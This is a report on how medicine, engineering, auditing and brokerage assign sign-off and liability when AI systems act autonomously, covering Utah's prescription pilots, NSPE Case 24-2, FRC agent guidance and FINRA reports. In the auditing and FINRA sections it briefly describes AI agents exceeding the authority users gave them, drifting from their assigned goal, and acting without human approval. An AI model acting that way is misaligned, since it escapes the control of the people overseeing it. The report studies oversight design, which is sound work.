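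In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. The AMA likewise warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch, though he does not oppose AI prescribing.

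The state refused to suspend the programme. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it didn't address the board's main worry, which was what happens when physicians no longer approve each one.

Doctronic's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board describes. Its proposal points out that clinicians frequently renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Delay can also harm patients, since someone who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic's renewals should therefore be compared with the ones patients get now, but nobody has yet published such a comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took up part of it in its *Policy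 Memorandum* (2026). When the Office considered whether to require access to patients' health records, it asked what information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

Smith's example suggests dividing the list by how much harm an unneeded drug could do before a physician reviews the case. An allergy tablet will rarely do much harm, but a blood thinner can. Continuing to have physicians approve blood thinner renewals would take little time, and most of the list could still be renewed automatically.

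Utah has widened the programme with three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review, Vaidya reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (6 October 2026). They cover first prescriptions for acne, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and further refills, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne system, from Nolla Health, may prescribe only certain creams and other skin treatments, and only to adults with milder acne. At first, two physicians must approve each prescription. If a severe adverse event occurs in these new treatment pilots, the system returns to full physician review. The original Doctronic agreement did not spell out this safeguard.

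### Who pays when no physician reads the result

If a radiologist using AI support misses a cancer, the patient can bring an ordinary malpractice claim, because the radiologist still read the mammogram. A family doctor who uses the retinal device, by contrast, orders the test but usually lacks the training to check the photographs, and the device is designed so that they don't have to. Holding the doctor liable for the reading would make them answer for a judgement they didn't make and could not have corrected.

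The AMA's policy, adopted in 2019, is that developers of autonomous diagnostic systems are in the best position to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and must accept it. The AMA suggests that they carry medical liability insurance and state in their user agreements that they accept liability. Digital Diagnostics has done both. Its founder, Abràmoff, has argued that a company that won't accept liability for its system's diagnoses should not sell the system as autonomous.

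This gives the maker a strong reason to test its product well, but the transfer covers only the device's reading, and only when the clinic uses the device as intended. A clinic that tests a patient outside the approved group, or fails to act on a positive result, can still be liable. The maker's promise to a clinic also doesn't stop a patient from suing the clinic, which would then have to recover the money from the maker or its insurer.

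It is harder to decide what counts as a failure. A device that detects 87 per cent of cases misses 13 of every 100 patients who have the disease, even when it works as the FDA expected. Those patients may struggle to prove that the device was defective or its maker careless, just as a patient can't win a malpractice case only by showing that a competent doctor missed something. A maker's promise to accept liability for "misdiagnosis" might cover them, or it might only let them sue the maker instead of the doctor. Makers could settle this by offering fixed compensation for serious missed disease, without requiring proof of a defect.

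Professional bodies don't all assign responsibility the same way. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, holds that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI. The two positions are compatible if the physician is responsible for choosing the device and acting on its result, and the maker is responsible for the result. They conflict if a medical board expects the physician to have caught an error that the device was supposed to free physicians from checking for.

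Utah has tried to keep both the company and a physician accountable. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. In its published answers, the state says each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers its AI or insure itself, but it doesn't say which Doctronic chose or name an insurer. The numbered terms of the original agreement don't require either. Patients have good reason to want to know how Doctronic is insured, because a company that insures itself can pay a large claim only if it has the money.

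Each renewal also carries the name of a licensed physician, whom the state describes as an accountable practitioner. But in the original agreement, the licensing division promised not to take action against physicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. That promise is hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that licensing standards are "untouched". It does protect physicians from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since they would otherwise face discipline for renewals they had never seen. But it also means that the bottle may name a physician who made no decision about the patient and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for that.

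Courts have rarely ruled on any of this. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) searched about 800 American injury cases involving software and found 51 that concerned physical harm to patients, many of them about conventional software. No court appears to have decided whether the maker or the clinic pays when an autonomous device misses a disease. A clinic that buys one should therefore treat the maker's promise as a contract and check what it covers, up to what amount, and whether an insurer backs it.

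## Sign-off in auditing, finance and engineering

Engineers seal drawings, auditors sign opinions on companies' accounts, and the chief executives of many brokerage firms certify their firms' trading controls every year. Whoever signs is responsible for the work, whether a junior colleague, a spreadsheet or an AI agent produced it. An American engineer would break the profession's rules by putting their name to a design they had made no decisions about, whereas in Utah a medicine bottle can name a physician who made no decision about the patient.

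Like a lawyer's approval, a signature shows who is accountable but not whether that person had a real chance to find the errors. Each profession therefore sets conditions for signing, and engineering's are the strictest.

### Responsible charge

An American engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active engagement in the work "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings isn't enough if the engineer took no part in developing them.

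The society's ethics board applied this definition to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced that September. The case concerns "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor, who used to check Engineer A's drafts, had recently retired. Engineer A used AI software on two jobs for one client, a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the groundwater equipment at a site Engineer A had been monitoring. The drafting tool used for the plans was new to the market.

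Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The client found it satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

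The board held that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had failed to keep responsible charge before sealing them. It accepted that the report was under Engineer A's direction and control, but still found fault with it because Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations.

The two findings are hard to reconcile with the definition. In both jobs Engineer A gathered the information, gave it to the software and reviewed the output. The main difference was how careful the review was, but under the definition even a careful review after the fact is insufficient. The case therefore leaves open whether a very thorough check of a finished AI design would be enough.

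NSPE's board compares AI to an intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem first sets guidelines and constraints, then questions the intern's recommendations, and accepts the result only after understanding it. NSPE expects engineers to treat AI the same way and to scrutinize its work at least as closely as a human's.

State boards license engineers and can discipline them, so their rules matter more in practice than the society's opinions. In North Carolina, according to training slides in NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026*, engineers must have the authority to change or reject both work in progress and final work, and must give direction throughout its development. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) make engineers fully responsible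 however much AI helped, and require them to keep calculations, drawings, and input and output data to show that they were in charge.

Being able to answer questions is a good practical test. If someone asked Engineer A why the plans had no shut-off valve, the answer "the software left it out" would show that nobody had decided to omit it.

### Calculation software and design agents

Engineers have sealed computer-assisted work for decades. The ethics board's view is that software may assist an engineer's judgement but may not replace it. In Case 90-6, the board approved of sealing documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software, whether the engineer or people under the engineer's direction had prepared them. In the later Case 98-3, it condemned an engineer who bought a CD-ROM advertised as making highway design as easy as clicking a mouse, and then offered design services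 without any experience in the field.

Calculation software usually meets that condition easily. Suppose an engineer needs a pump to lift 20 litres of water a second through 30 metres, and expects it to be 70 per cent efficient. The power it needs is

density × gravity × flow × height ÷ efficiency = 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.02 × 30 ÷ 0.7,

or about 8,400 watts. The engineer chose the flow, the height and the type of pump. The program only did the arithmetic, and the engineer can repeat it on paper in a minute.

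Suppose the engineer tells an AI agent to lower the water table at the site by two metres as cheaply as possible. The agent decides how many wells to drill, where to put them, and whether to include a spare pump or a valve to stop water flowing back. It could get every calculation right and still produce a dangerous design by leaving out the valve to save money. These design choices are engineering decisions, and under the definition the engineer or someone under the engineer's direction has to make them.

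Finished drawings show where the wells are, but not which other layouts the agent rejected or why. A missing valve is harder to notice than a badly drawn one, as Engineer A's case shows. And if the agent completes the design in ten minutes, the engineer has no chance to direct the work in progress.

An engineer can make the agent stop for review at set points during the design. They could first write down the design criteria and the safety features that regulations require, then approve the layout of the wells before the agent sizes the pumps, and check the details last. This takes longer than one review at the end, and it may not be worth it for a small, standard job if an independent engineer would catch the same errors in the finished design. But an engineer who chose the layout has already thought about what could go wrong with it, while a reviewer who starts from a finished drawing has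 to reconstruct that reasoning. Under the licensing boards' current rules, an engineer who wants to seal the design has to work this way anyway.

### What auditors check and keep on file

An auditor signs an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated. In the UK, the senior auditor on the job signs in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the US, the firm signs the report and names the lead partner in a separate filing. Auditors can't examine every transaction, so they offer reasonable assurance rather than certainty. They can therefore tolerate some errors from a tool, as long as the audit as a whole still provides that assurance.

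The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls the guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance explains how to apply existing auditing standards and, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, creates no new ones.

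The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes agentic systems by their ability to pursue a goal over several steps without human instruction at each one. A system can be agentic without being able to learn. The guidance separates "review", which means checking the final output, from "oversight", which happens at control points along the way. At these points, a person looks at intermediate results, authorises an action or chooses what the system does next.

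Auditors need the second kind because an agent can make mistakes that don't show in its final output. For example, an agent can hold only a limited amount of text, so it may repeatedly shorten its record of the job until its version of the goal has drifted from what the auditor asked for. If it then gives a tidy answer to a slightly different question, that answer can easily pass a final review.

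How much a person must check depends on what the result is used for. In one hypothetical example from the FRC, a tool summarises board minutes to help an auditor spot risks. The firm still makes the auditor read the minutes, because it doubts that current models are consistent enough. In another, a tool reads a company's sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor tests the contracts with high scores, but nobody checks the scores one by one. The firm relies on having tested the tool in advance, and on the tool referring uncertain cases to a person.

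The auditor's file for that second tool must record:

- that the auditor used it, and why it suited this audit
- which contracts it selected, and the signs of risk it found in each
- the tests the auditor then carried out

The firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally, following the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025). This division is sensible because the audit team can explain what it did with the contracts, and the firm can explain why it trusted the tool. If an update materially changes the tool's performance, the firm may decide to certify it again.

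The weak point is the contracts that the tool doesn't select. Suppose it selects 100 of 1,000 contracts, including 45 of the 50 risky ones. The other five are among the 900 that this procedure leaves untested. The FRC wants auditors to watch for signs of trouble in those 900 while they test the selected contracts, but that testing gives them very little information about the others. Reading a random 50 of the 900 would help somewhat, but the sample would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the five. Other audit procedures may catch the risky contracts that are still missed.

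The contract tool also has very little autonomy. The FRC acknowledges that people designed its whole workflow and that the tool can make choices only within it. An agent that planned its own audit procedures would need many more control points, and the FRC leaves firms to decide where to put them. Its guidance is a good account of what to consider, but a partner who must soon sign off an audit may want firmer instructions.

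### The American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates auditors of companies listed in the United States. According to Fieldguide, which sells AI software to audit firms, the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, and its project on data and technology is still at the research stage.

Instead, auditors have to apply general rules. In 2024, the PCAOB amended its standards to cover the analysis of large amounts of electronic data, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments apply to any technology, including AI. PCAOB (2025) added worked examples for one of the new paragraphs, which covers whether auditors can rely on electronic information that a company received from outside.

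According to Fieldguide's summary of PCAOB staff findings on how firms use generative AI, auditors should document an AI-assisted procedure like any other, by recording the information they used, the output and the reasoning behind their conclusion. Some firms were keeping generative AI out of audit procedures because they worried about privacy and reliability.

That rule works well enough for a single answer from a chatbot. With an agent, "the reasoning behind the conclusion" could mean the auditor's reasoning or the fifty steps the agent took. A file that recorded only the auditor's reasoning would not show whether the agent had skipped half the invoices. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validation and documentation. Bloomberg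 Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that by May 2026 dozens of letters had asked the board, which had new leadership, to change its priorities, with AI near the top of the list.

### Trading algorithms

Finance has longer experience with software that acts by itself. A trading algorithm can place thousands of orders before anyone reads one, so approving each order was never realistic. American regulators focused on the code and the limits around it.

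FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, published *Regulatory Notice 15-09* in March 2015 after investigating firms whose algorithms had gone wrong. The notice advised firms to approve changes to the code, have people other than its developers test it, and start new strategies on a small scale. It also advised them to keep old versions and a plain description of what each algorithm is meant to do, watch new code in real time, and be able to switch it off in very few steps. In 2016, FINRA announced that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms would have to register, which links named individuals to the code.

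The limits come from the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject orders above set credit, price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates. Its surveillance staff must get reports of trades as soon as they happen. The broker must generally control the limits itself and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the limits comply with the rule and that the review took place.

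The chief executive thus signs for the controls, without having approved any particular trade. This signature can also mean little, because a chief executive has little idea what they are certifying if the annual review was poorly documented. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms' failures to document that review, including some firms with no inventory of the systems and limits they had examined.

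### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes AI agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". It warns first that agents may act without human validation and approval. They may also exceed the authority their user gave them or meant to give them, and their many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace, which makes an audit difficult. The report's other concerns are leaks of sensitive data, gaps in agents' specialist knowledge, and badly chosen rewards that could lead agents to harm investors.

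FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an AI agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions. It doesn't require any of these measures for agents in particular. Its rules are meant to be neutral about technology, and its existing supervision rule already requires firms to have a reasonably designed system for overseeing their business.

The older controls only partly work for agents. If an algorithm is meant to sell 100,000 shares over a day in orders of up to 500, and a bug makes it send an order for 50,000, a size limit blocks the order. But an agent instructed to reduce a client's exposure to oil companies might sell 400 shares in a company that it has wrongly classified as an oil producer. That order would pass the size limit. The limit still caps the damage from any one order, but it can't detect that the agent has misapplied its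 instruction.

Reviewing an agent's code is also less informative than reviewing a trading algorithm's. A reviewer can read the algorithm's rule for splitting up orders, whereas the agent's choice depends on its model, its instructions and the information it has recently read. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 article by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, makes a similar point: agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. However, some trading algorithms also adapt to the market in ways their designers would struggle to predict.

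Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* argues that the burden on firms is moving from reviewing content to governing "automated conduct". That is true of a compliance department that mostly reads emails and advertisements, but trading desks have governed automated conduct for years. Their pilots, limits and off switches are a better starting point for supervising agents than rules about reading drafts.

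FINRA became more specific a year later in its 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026 and described in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The suggested practices now include limiting agents' access to systems, keeping detailed activity logs, giving clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. In January, Ruppert had listed agents that execute trades among the types firms were beginning to explore, so a firm that follows the new suggestion would have to give up that use. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI of some kind, twice the share of a year earlier.

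Keeping agents away from trading systems is a sound precaution while firms can't reliably trace what an agent did. But it won't stop a broker from acting on an agent's bad advice.

### What each signature covers

| Profession | What someone signs | What must have happened first | Does the binding rule separate automation from autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | An engineer seals the plans or report | The engineer directed the work throughout, and made or controlled the decisions | No, the same test covers drafting software, AI and interns |
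| Auditing | The auditor signs an opinion on the accounts | The audit team gathered enough reliable evidence, evaluated it and documented its work | No, but the FRC's guidance adds control points for agentic systems |
| Finance (brokers with market access) | The chief executive certifies the trading controls | The firm set limits on orders and reviewed its controls within the year | No, but FINRA's reports treat AI agents as a separate risk |

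A broker could meet the market access rule by capping an agent's orders, checking its trades afterwards and reviewing the controls every year, without anyone approving any trade in advance. An engineer who supervised a design agent that way would not be allowed to seal its plans. The difference makes sense because a broker can limit the size of orders in advance, but no limit on a design agent's output would cap the harm from a missing safety valve.
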